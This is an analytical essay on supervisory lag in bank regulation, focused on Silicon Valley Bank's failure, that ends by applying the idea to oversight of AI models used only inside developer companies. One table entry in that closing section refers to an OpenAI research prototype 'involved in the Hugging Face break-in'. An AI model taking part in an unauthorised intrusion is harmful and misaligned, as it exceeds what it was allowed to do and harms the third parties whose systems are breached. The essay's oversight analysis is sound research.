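Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed a different early-warning measure, the nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which accounts for bad assets before the bank has written them off. In *Clock's Running Out to Fix Prompt Corrective Action*, Kupiec cites an academic estimate that losses to the insurance fund in the crisis would have been more than 25 per cent lower if regulators had closed banks within 90 days of the ratio falling below 2 per cent. The estimate is for a threshold applied with hindsight to one crisis, and the saving must be weighed against the cost of closing any bank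 that would have recovered.

Regulators have tried to use measures other than capital before. In the 1990s they looked for a way to build loan concentration into the capital rules but could not find a reliable enough measure. The 1991 law also provided for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings, but in 1994 Congress gave regulators much more discretion over them. GAO found in 2007 that regulators had made little use of that authority. A trigger based on bad loans would also give banks a new reason to hide them, for example by easing a struggling borrower's terms so that the loan no longer counts as overdue. The trigger would probably still give earlier warning than capital does, but the lead may be smaller than the 2007 figures suggest, because little depended on the bad-loan ratio at the time.

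### Dressing up for the reporting date

Banks can also adjust their balance sheets for the reporting date, a practice called window dressing, which can be legal. A bank might use spare cash to repay short-term borrowing on 30 June and borrow again on 1 July. Its Call Report would be accurate for 30 June but misleading about the rest of the quarter.

Suppose a bank has $380 million of tier 1 capital and normally holds $10 billion of assets. Its leverage ratio is 3.8 per cent, below the 4 per cent it needs to count as adequately capitalized. If the ratio depended only on assets on the last day of the quarter, the bank could reach 4 per cent by shedding $500 million of assets overnight.

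The capital rule largely prevents this by using average total assets over the quarter. Shedding $500 million for one day out of 91 lowers the average by only about $5.5 million, which barely changes the ratio. To reach 4 per cent by shrinking only in the last week, the bank would have to shed $6.5 billion, or 65 per cent of its assets.

Average assets describe the middle of the quarter better than its end. If a bank's assets grow steadily by 10 per cent over the quarter, a leverage ratio of 3.9 per cent on the last day will be reported as about 4.1 per cent, which is above the threshold. In effect, the reported figure is about 45 days older than its date implies. The FDIC has reserved the right to avoid this by using assets at the end of the period instead of the average when it sees fit.

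The averaging provision covers total assets, so it does not apply to the three ratios that use risk-weighted assets. The bank that lost $6 million in April has $79 million of capital against $1 billion of risk-weighted assets. Selling $12.5 million of corporate loans at full value just before 30 June and buying Treasury bonds instead would return its ratio to exactly 8 per cent. Selling loans takes longer and costs more than repaying short-term debt, which offers some protection. Requiring daily averages for these ratios too would offer more, but banks would then have to calculate risk weights every day, and some still prepare parts of the quarterly report by hand.

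### The same figures from every bank

The screening models depend on more than 4,000 banks reporting the same quantities in the Call Report, under the same definitions, for the same day. This makes banks comparable. A bad-loan ratio of 3 per cent means little by itself, but at the end of 2007 it was three times the figure at peer banks. Common definitions also let researchers use hundreds of past failures to estimate how much each ratio matters, then apply the estimates to a bank that has never been in trouble.

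The agencies also use the same data to calculate deposit insurance premiums and to check whether a merger would give one bank more than 10 per cent of all deposits at insured institutions. Misreporting can therefore distort several decisions, and federal law penalizes false reports. These penalties deter invented figures more effectively than optimistic estimates. A banker who sincerely expects a late-paying property developer to recover can carry the loan at close to full value, and a supervisor who wants to dispute that has to read the loan file.

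## What examiners on site learn, and how fast it goes stale

Examiners read the loan files at most US banks once every 12 or 18 months. The 1991 law that created prompt corrective action requires a full on-site examination every year but allows the longer cycle for small banks in good condition. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023. On average, an examination began 415 days after the previous one and lasted 31 days. In the year before a bank failed, the average gap was 177 days and the average examination lasted 51 days.

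If a problem arises at a random moment and the supervisor learns of it when the next examination ends, the average lag is about 214 days on a 12-month cycle, nearly three times the lag of the Call Report, and about 305 days on an 18-month cycle. Supervisors also usually schedule examinations months ahead so that both sides can prepare.

Examiners make up for this slowness by seeing material that reporting forms don't cover, such as internal audit reports, board papers and risk models. The law also lets examiners of national banks question officers under oath. A bank can give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one excuse for withholding them.

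At the end of an examination, examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. The rating is called CAMELS, after the initials of the six areas. It was called CAMEL until regulators added market risk in 1997. Only the bank's senior managers and the supervisors' staff know the rating. The examiners also write a detailed report, which may order the bank to correct faults.

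### A team all year round

The examination team at one of the largest banks reviews one part of the business after another and meets managers between reviews, so it can ask about a loss in the week it happens. The team hardly has to wait for scheduled reports on matters it is watching, but a few dozen people cannot watch everything in a bank with thousands of traders and lenders.

The team also has fresher figures from form FR 2052a, a confidential report to the Federal Reserve in which large banking companies break down their cash, funding and expected payments by type, counterparty and maturity. Some companies file it every business day and others monthly. The average wait for the next reference date is therefore half a day for a daily filer and about 15 days for a monthly one, compared with 45.5 days for the Call Report. Daily reporting suits liquidity because depositors can withdraw money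 much faster than loans go bad.

### Fewer visits and fewer staff

US agencies reduced examination in several ways in 2025 and 2026. In September 2026 they extended the 18-month examination cycle to banks with up to $6 billion in assets, double the previous limit (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks must still be well capitalized and well managed to qualify. For banks that move to the longer cycle, the change adds about 91 days to the average lag for findings that only an examination can produce. It affects few banks, because the $3 billion limit already covered roughly 94 per cent of all banks when Congress set it in 2018, according to a House debate reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026).

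The FDIC normally examines a bank continuously once its assets reach a threshold, which the agency raised from $10 billion to $30 billion. Banks between those sizes now get fewer reviews and fewer dedicated examiners than before, but more attention than banks the agency examines only periodically.

The OCC kept the examination that the law requires but dropped the extra work its own policy had required at banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Until the end of 2025, its examiners generally had to check every quarter whether these banks had corrected known faults and violations. Under the OCC's *Examinations* (2025), examiners decide when to check and are to rely more on quarterly monitoring from the office and on the bank's own reports. This could free examiners for more serious risks, but the OCC could also take longer to find out that a bank has not fixed a problem.

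In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, set out a plan to shrink its supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that this would make supervisors slower to act on risks, as Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reports. Because the division is in Washington and most of the system's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, the cuts may lengthen the decision lag more than the information lag.

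### How long a rating stays useful

A rating describes a bank on the date of the figures behind it, and the bank keeps changing afterwards. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how soon a rating becomes a worse guide to failure than fresh Call Report data. They used the latest ratings available at the end of 1987 for 9,880 commercial banks, 244 of which failed between April 1988 and March 1990.

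For comparison, Cole and Gunther built a statistical model from seven Call Report ratios, much like GAO's failure model. They estimated the weights from earlier failures, so the model used only what supervisors could have known at the time. They then ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth of each ranking.

| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by model |
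| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third quarter of 1987 or later | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second quarter of 1987 or later | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| First quarter of 1987 or later | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings up to two quarters old predicted failures about as well as the model did. When ratings three quarters old were included, the ratings did clearly worse than the model. Over the whole sample, the model caught about 34 more of the 244 failures than the ratings did. It still gave many false alarms, since nearly four in five of the 988 banks it ranked in the riskiest tenth survived the period.

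The last row probably exaggerates the effect of a rating's age. In the 1980s supervisors tended to wait longer before re-examining banks that looked sound. If one of these banks later failed, it had often deteriorated since the last examination, so its old rating was bound to look inaccurate.

Some of the model's accuracy also comes from examiners' work. When they find that a bank has not recorded a loss, they make it do so, and the correction then appears in the Call Report. Cole and Gunther suggest this is why even the most recent ratings barely beat the model.

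Correia and colleagues later measured these corrections. In a quarter that followed an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2 per cent chance of revising it upwards. Revisions after examinations could account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. Some of these banks might have corrected their figures anyway, but examiners must have caused at least some of the revisions. Among banks where federal and state examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, revisions were more common after federal visits.

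Without examinations, then, the quarterly figures would have been less accurate, and so would the model that beat the old ratings.

### What an old finding still adds

An outdated rating may still contain information missing from the latest Call Report, such as a judgement about the bank's managers. Hirtle and Lopez examined whether old ratings retain this value in a 1999 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review*. They linked each of almost 49,500 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to the same bank's previous one.

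They built two models to predict a bank's next rating. The first used mainly Call Report data. The second added the previous rating and weighted it according to its age. If the second model predicted better, the old rating must have contained useful information that the current figures did not.

To test this fairly, they estimated both models on one year's examinations and used them to forecast the next year's. They scored the forecasts with

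−(1/N) × Σ ln(pₙ)

where N is the number of banks and pₙ is the probability that the model gave to the rating bank n actually received. A lower score is better. A forecast that gave the correct rating an 80 per cent chance scores 0.22, and one that gave it 40 per cent scores 0.92.

The old rating improved the forecasts for 1990 and 1991 until it was six or seven quarters old. In later years, when the industry was healthier, it helped for ten to twelve quarters. The gain was moderate. In 1990, adding a rating no more than six quarters old raised the share of correct predictions from about 67 to 75 per cent. When the rating was older, the predictions were right only about 40 per cent of the time, with or without it.

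Findings about weak banks went stale much sooner. Lopez (1999), in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, reports that for banks previously rated 3 or worse, the old rating stopped being useful after three to six quarters. Lopez treats all these figures as upper limits, since they mark the point at which no useful information is left, and recommends examining banks before then.

The two studies can therefore both be right. Cole and Gunther compared an old rating with new figures and found that the figures predicted better after two quarters. Hirtle and Lopez tested whether an old rating added information to new figures, and it did for at least six quarters. The first study also predicted bank failure, while the second predicted the next rating. Examiners can read their predecessors' ratings and may hesitate to depart from them. If so, an old rating would help to predict the next one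 even after it had stopped describing the bank, and the longer estimates would overstate how long ratings stay accurate.

Correia and colleagues' newer data are consistent with this. Ratings identified about 75 per cent of banks that failed within a year, with false alarms at fewer than 1 per cent of surviving banks. Over longer horizons, simple measures of bank performance predicted failure better than ratings did. Just over half of the ratings in the five years before failure were still 1 or 2, the two best grades, compared with only 7 per cent in the final year. Ratings were more accurate close to failure partly because examiners visit troubled banks more often, and partly because supervisors themselves usually decide when to close a bank.

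Findings about what an AI company's models can do would probably go stale faster than any of this. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 129 days, as METR estimates, it grows about 2.7-fold in two quarters and 19-fold in six. Findings about managers, security or internal controls might last longer, as the judgement of a bank's management in an old rating may.

### Whether supervisors or markets know first

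Investors also study banks, and they update their opinions every trading day. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compared investors' assessments of large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with those of supervisors, using data from 1989 to 1992. It tested whether each group's assessments helped to forecast the other's, and which group better predicted changes in a company's performance.

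Neither supervisors nor the markets consistently had information first. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other, but supervisors' assessments had little connection with share prices. Supervisors were generally worse than both the stock and bond markets at predicting performance, except after a recent inspection.

The weak link with share prices may reflect different incentives more than different knowledge. Supervisors and bondholders worry mainly about losses, but shareholders also profit when a risk pays off. Examiners do find things that shareholders have missed. Hirtle and Lopez cite earlier work by Berger and Davies, which found that share prices tended to fall after examiners downgraded a bank, even though the rating was secret.

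Market prices are a useful supplement for supervisors between visits, but mainly at large companies. Most small banks have no traded shares or bonds whose prices could warn supervisors.

### When the examiners left

Examinations inform supervisors, but they may also change what banks do, because managers who expect a visit have a reason to avoid risks they would have to explain. This deterrence is hard to measure. Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less could make examination look harmful.

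An office move in 1983 provided a better test. Savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for homes, had their own regional supervisors. The supervisory office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within months of the decision, and 37 of its 48 supervisory staff resigned. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions. Examinations per institution fell by 28 per cent, and many of the examinations still carried out lasted only part of a day.

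*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered institutions in the five states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them followed the same federal rules, so only the supervision differed. The share of assets in riskier property investments, such as construction loans, rose on average 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected region, and over 7 points more by the end of 1985. Total assets there also grew 15 to 21 per cent more.

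The region's dependence on oil does not seem to explain the increase. The increase was also clear in a comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, and leaving out Texas made little difference. Commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no such increase.

The institutions' reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others because of items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without such items, the ratio fell by about 1 point. The institutions would have moved further from crossing a trigger based on reported capital while they were becoming weaker.

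Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, causing roughly 24 additional failures that cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Supervisors were also slower to close insolvent institutions. Institutions that failed in the region were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the 3 per cent capital requirement a year earlier.

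Early in 1986 the other regions lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examination, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. The visiting staff knew almost nothing about the individual institutions when they arrived, so the effect cannot have depended on knowledge built up over time. Deterrence may not explain all of it either, because the visitors also brought many enforcement actions and made more than 500 criminal referrals. The earlier lapse in supervision is clearer evidence of deterrence, since managers took more risk once they were less likely to have to answer for it.

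Examinations can also deter harm, so the daily chance of harm, h, may depend on how often they happen. The earlier calculations held h constant. Suppose harm follows a crossing by a year on average, and a supervisor learns of the crossing only when a 31-day examination ends. On a 12-month cycle, the chance that harm comes before the supervisor knows is 42 per cent. On an 18-month cycle it is 52 per cent if h stays the same. If the longer gap also raised h by a fifth, roughly the proportional increase in failures that Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, the chance would be 58 per cent.

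An extra six months between visits should have a much smaller effect on behaviour than the near-collapse of supervision, so 58 per cent is probably too high. The savings institutions also had very little capital and had recently gained permission to make loans they did not understand. Rezende and Wu provide closer evidence on ordinary cycles by comparing banks on either side of the limits that determine how often supervisors must visit. Banks examined more often had fewer loan losses and late payments, according to an earlier version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper (2017).

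### Objections to constant examination

Examiners who work beside the same managers for years may come to see the bank as its managers do, a problem known as capture. The clearest evidence that examiners differ in strictness comes from smaller banks that federal and state examiners visit in turn. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners gave the same bank worse ratings than state examiners did. State examiners may have been more lenient because they were too close to local banks, but also because they had fewer resources or gave more weight to local lending.

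A similar comparison is possible in the euro area, where a central supervisor took over the largest banks. Those banks then had to hold more capital against the same borrowers than banks under national supervisors did. This removed the favourable treatment national supervisors had given larger banks. But the banks' risk models also lost some information, which suggests a drawback to supervising from a distance.

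Lenient supervision can make bank failures more expensive. Correia and colleagues used the alternating visits to identify banks that happened to get a stricter supervisor early in the 2008 financial crisis. Stricter supervision raised the chance that a bank failed during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, from an average of about 3.4 per cent, because supervisors closed weak banks they might otherwise have left open. Those banks closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less.

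None of this shows that resident teams are especially prone to capture, because the banks in the alternating scheme had less than $10 billion in assets and so generally had no resident team. There is even some evidence that being close helps. Research by Gopalan and colleagues, cited by Kandrac and Schlusche, found that banks further from their supervisor's office had more debt and were more likely to fail. Moving individual examiners between banks would address the personal ties, but each new examiner would need time to learn how the bank works.

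A second objection is the cost to banks and the public. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the OCC and the Federal Reserve together employ more than 5,300 examiners. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) tested the effect of extra supervisory attention by comparing the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower by size in other districts. The top-ranked banks received more attention. They held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, yet grew as fast and were as profitable as the others.

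The reduction in risk is also evidence against complete capture, since attention from captured supervisors would probably not have reduced it. But the finding on cost may not hold in a crisis, because Correia and colleagues found that banks with stricter supervisors cut their lending during one. *Bank Supervision*, a research review by Hirtle and Kovner, also found more agreement that supervision reduces risk than on what it costs.

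The objection that has most influenced recent policy is that examiners spend too much time on minor faults in paperwork and procedure. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* describes a memo in which the FDIC told examiners to rewrite or close existing findings that did not fit its new focus on material financial risks. *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* (Alix, 2026) reports that regulators have also proposed giving more weight to measurable finances and less to subjective risks in the CAMELS rating. The agencies had not yet finished the rule on findings or the new ratings when the FDIC's chairman, Hill (2026), testified to Congress in June.

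The complaint is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because the findings are confidential. A bank that must answer dozens of small criticisms may well give less attention to a large one. But weak procedures can be an early sign of trouble, and Alix reports concern that the new ratings could leave banks less able to respond to a computer failure or the sudden loss of a chief executive. The supervisor also already has most of the measurable finances from the Call Report, so a rating that follows those figures more closely can add less new information.

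## When supervisors know and still act late: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its examiners when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. Only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk, which had by then produced unrealized losses almost as large as the bank's capital. Federal Reserve staff who monitor banks' figures had flagged those losses nine months earlier.

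Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the investors who fund them. During the boom of 2020 and 2021, these customers deposited money faster than the bank could lend it, so it bought long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began drawing down their deposits. About 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured at the end of that year, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

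The dates below come from two official reviews of what happened. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives its main findings, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that the staff wrote with hindsight and that longer work might lead to other conclusions. The second, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), came from the central bank's inspector general in September.

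| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Start of 2018 | The bank has about $50 billion in assets |
| December 2020 | Its assets pass $100 billion |
| 3 May 2021 | Examiners rate it 2 overall and 1, the best grade, for liquidity |
| June 2021 | It moves to the Federal Reserve's large-bank group, with about $161 billion in assets |
| 2 November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity |
| 31 May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
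| June 2022 | Surveillance staff list it among the banks with the highest unrealized losses |
| 17 August 2022 | Its overall and management ratings fall to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
| 15 November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding that its interest-rate models are unreliable |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Board of Governors, using the bank as an example |
| 8 March 2023 | Its parent company announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise about $2 billion |
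| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers ask for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank |

### A trigger based on size

The Federal Reserve's large-bank group takes over supervision once a bank's assets average $100 billion over four quarters. Silicon Valley Bank was growing so fast that this average trailed far behind its current assets. When the bank moved to the group in June 2021, its assets were already 1.6 times the threshold. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the move happened in February, but the new team took over only in the middle of the year. The team did not reach full strength until August 2022, when the bank had $211 billion in assets.

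Until the move, supervisors gave the bank less attention as it grew. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Federal Reserve OIG found that a planning model designed for community banks recommended 3,920 hours on credit and 50 on liquidity for 2019. Examiners spent more hours in total than the model recommended, but some staff felt they had to stay close to its recommendations.

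### What supervisors knew

The new team found serious weaknesses quickly. Its liquidity examination began on 16 August 2021 and produced findings 78 days later. The bank's stress tests relied on unsuitable assumptions about depositors, and its plan for raising cash in an emergency was unrealistic.

The team considered lowering the bank's ratings that autumn. But its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided to gather more evidence first. The downgrade came 288 days after the liquidity findings. Interviews and meeting records confirm that examiners in this case hesitated to depart from their predecessors' judgements, a tendency that studies of old ratings could only suggest.

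When supervisors downgraded the bank, they announced that they would draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that would commit the bank's directors to fixing the problems. According to the Federal Reserve, several offices had to agree on the text, and supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, 205 days after the downgrade.

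Supervisors also had evidence that the bank was short of usable cash. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and its own test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion at the end of August. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the parent company) concludes that the shortfall apparently broke the rules and that it justified an order to raise liquidity at once. Supervisors instead accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational". In October the bank changed its assumptions, which made the shortfall look smaller, and supervisors planned to review the change in 2023.

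Supervisors could see the interest-rate losses just as clearly. The June 2022 surveillance report ranked banks by unrealized losses relative to their highest-quality capital, and every bank ranked above Silicon Valley Bank was smaller, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The report warned that such banks might have to sell securities at a loss if depositors left. Yet in the August ratings letter, supervisors treated the bank's large holdings of government-backed securities as a source of safety. The examination team had put off a full review of interest-rate risk until 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

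At a meeting on 1 November 2022, examiners proposed lowering the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3. They planned to tell the bank in the first quarter of 2023, but it failed 129 days after the meeting with the old rating still in force. In a memo of 1 December, staff had identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and noted that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, including money held off the balance sheet.

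Nobody could have reported the speed of the run in advance. The next Call Report would have described the bank's condition on 31 March and arrived about seven weeks after the bank closed. Even a daily report for 8 March would have shown only that the bank was vulnerable to a run. Supervisors already knew much of this because an examination report from March 2019 had described the bank's funding as concentrated and potentially volatile at short notice.

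### Why the capital rule did nothing

The bank's last Call Report, for 31 December 2022, showed $15.5 billion of equity, about 7 per cent of its assets. The bank was classed as well capitalized, so the prompt corrective action rules did not require a capital plan or limit its dividends or growth.

A bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures can carry it at roughly what it paid, so a fall in the market price does not reduce its reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses on these held-to-maturity securities grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. If the capital rules had deducted these losses, only about $0.3 billion of equity would have remained before tax, and the bank would have been critically undercapitalized. Tax relief on the losses might have lifted it out of that category, but probably not out of the next one up, "significantly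 undercapitalized".

Staff told the Board of Governors in February 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank's total unrealized losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital by the third quarter of 2022. A trigger for restrictions that counted these losses would have applied by early November at the latest, once the bank had filed its Call Report for that quarter, about four months before it failed. The same trigger would also have restricted banks whose depositors stayed and whose bonds later repaid in full.

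A different trigger did take effect, but its consequences were mild. In September 2022, within weeks of the downgrade, the Federal Reserve notified the parent company that it was no longer "well managed" and restricted its expansion into some financial businesses. This trigger depended on the ratings, so the months supervisors spent on the downgrade delayed it too.

### Weak rules, slow supervisors or an unprecedented run

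In 2018, Congress relaxed the standards for large banks and the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve estimates that these changes postponed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. It also calculates that, under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been short of the liquid assets it needed by about 9 per cent in December 2022 and about 17 per cent in February 2023. Under those rules, its parent's regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower, because it would have had to deduct losses on securities available for sale.

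Even with the capital change, the bank would still have been well capitalized, and the liquidity rule is designed for 30 days of stress, but this run took two days. Probably neither would have stopped the run once it began, though a bank facing tighter requirements might have bought different securities. Starting close supervision earlier looks more important, since the new team needed only 78 days to document weaknesses that its predecessors had missed or underrated.

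The evidence that supervisors were slow is stronger, and some of it comes from the Federal Reserve, whose own review described an approach that was too deliberative and relied on consensus. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had not ranked their findings by importance or focused them on the financial risks that brought the bank down. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that supervisors cited 54 issues before the failure but never ordered the bank to change its securities holdings.

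A new official reassessment gives this explanation the most weight. Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences and announced the first findings in September 2026. The firm blames a culture of risk aversion and diffuse decision-making among supervisory staff, and rejects deregulation and social media as causes, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Bowman has since said that supervisors knew of the major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). That timing matches the date of the surveillance report.

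The rejection of deregulation as an explanation is less secure. The preliminary report mainly assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the firm's connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules, and noted that Bowman had voted for them. The firm's founder promised to focus on "facts, not politics" (American Banker, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

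Slow supervision is also hard to separate from the change in policy. In interviews for the 2023 review, staff described pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its information technology, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. No written policy required this caution, and the Federal Reserve admits that its effect is hard to judge. But if the staff's account is right, a culture of risk aversion and a policy of lighter supervision partly overlap as explanations for the delay.

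The third explanation, that nobody could have planned for such a run, is correct about the run's speed. In 2008 Wachovia lost about $10 billion of deposits in 8 days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in 16, each little more than $1 billion a day. Early in 2023 supervisors rechecking Silicon Valley Bank's stress test thought it might understate withdrawals over 30 days by as much as $27 billion, but customers took out $42 billion in one day.

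This better explains why the bank failed within two days of its announcement than why it was so exposed. The loss that alarmed depositors came from securities whose risks staff had identified months before. The bank also did not test its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2022 and could not move collateral there quickly. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, but might have made its failure more orderly.

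### How much faster data would have helped

A surveillance report written in June 2022 could not have used the second-quarter Call Report, so its figures were probably for 31 March. Those figures reached the supervisor around the end of April, about 310 days before the failure. Supervisors had still not ordered the bank to reduce its interest-rate risk when it failed, so the decision lag was at least that long. The information lag from a quarterly report, at most 121 days, would account for about a fifth of the total delay on average and 28 per cent at worst.

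Instant reporting would have led supervisors to act before the bank failed only if they were within those 121 days of acting when it closed. They may have been that close on some measures, because they planned to issue both the enforcement agreement and the lower market-risk rating in the first quarter of 2023. But neither would have quickly replaced lost capital or made depositors less likely to withdraw their money.

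A faster decision could have made more difference. If supervisors had taken the 44 days assumed in the earlier examples, they would have acted by about mid-June 2022. The bank began removing its hedges against rising rates that March and removed the last in July, so an order in June could still have preserved some protection. By November, when examiners issued their finding on the interest-rate models, an order to sell securities would have forced the bank to realize large losses, and such losses set off the run in March 2023.

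The formula also leaves out the time a company needs to comply. If a remedy takes 200 days, a supervisor that acts 100 days before the harm has acted too late. Silicon Valley Bank had only partly fixed the faults in its emergency funding plan when it failed, 493 days after examiners reported them.

The changes now under way at least target the longer part of the delay, although one failure cannot show how long supervisors usually take. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* that Bowman wants new reporting practices among the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. These could help examiners shift their focus sooner after surveillance warnings, but an enforcement agreement would still take months if every office involved must approve the text.

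## What happens while a model is used only inside the company

During the first weeks or months that a developer uses a frontier model internally, public authorities may not even know the model exists. Federal Reserve staff, by contrast, could see Silicon Valley Bank's losses nine months before it failed.

Companies rarely publish how long they use a model only internally. One of the few firm figures is for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the model was available internally for at least six weeks before it was announced. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, so internal use had begun by 24 February. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says less precisely that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months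 inside the company before release.

The table gives dates for five models. Dashes mark dates that remain unclear.

| Model | First internal use | First notice to any government | Announcement | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | – (training ended August 2022) | – | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Mathematics model with an olympiad gold-medal score (OpenAI) | – | – | By August 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 |
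| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 or earlier | – | 7 April 2026 | – |
| Research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | – (under test by 8 July 2026) | – | By 26 August 2026 | Still internal on 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Perhaps late July 2026 | – | By 1 September 2026 | By 6 September 2026 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended. Staff could have worked with the finished model for at most that long before release, since some or all of the time may have gone on testing and further adjustment.

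Training and use are also hard to separate for Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows that the company was running training experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, most of them to test new safety and security measures. It doesn't say when staff began using Astra for their own work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that they began in late July, because OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher rose steeply from then on. If that is right, internal use lasted roughly five or six weeks. But Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes rapid growth that might have produced a steep rise without a new model.

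The column for governments is empty, so outsiders cannot calculate the information lag for any of these models. Governments didn't necessarily hear late, since companies may well have briefed officials in private.

Under the quarterly reporting imagined earlier, a list of internal models would be due 30 days after each reference date. If Anthropic began using Mythos Preview in February, the model would have appeared on the list for 31 March, due on 30 April, which was 23 days after the announcement. If Willison's guess is right, Astra's whole period of internal use fell between two quarter-ends, so it would first have appeared on a list due on 30 October, at least 54 days after release. But if staff were using GPT-4 by the end of September 2022, the supervisor would have known about it more than four months before release.

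Some models may never reach customers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, possibly for as long as they use them. A company whose model speeds up research has a commercial reason not to sell the same help to its competitors. If it never releases the model, a duty to inform that begins at release would never apply.

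### What companies use the models for

Companies use their internal models mainly to build more AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this work changed at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents much as people did at other technology companies. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files on their own.

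OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by stage of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. In January 2026 they used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny share. In one sign of the change, fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

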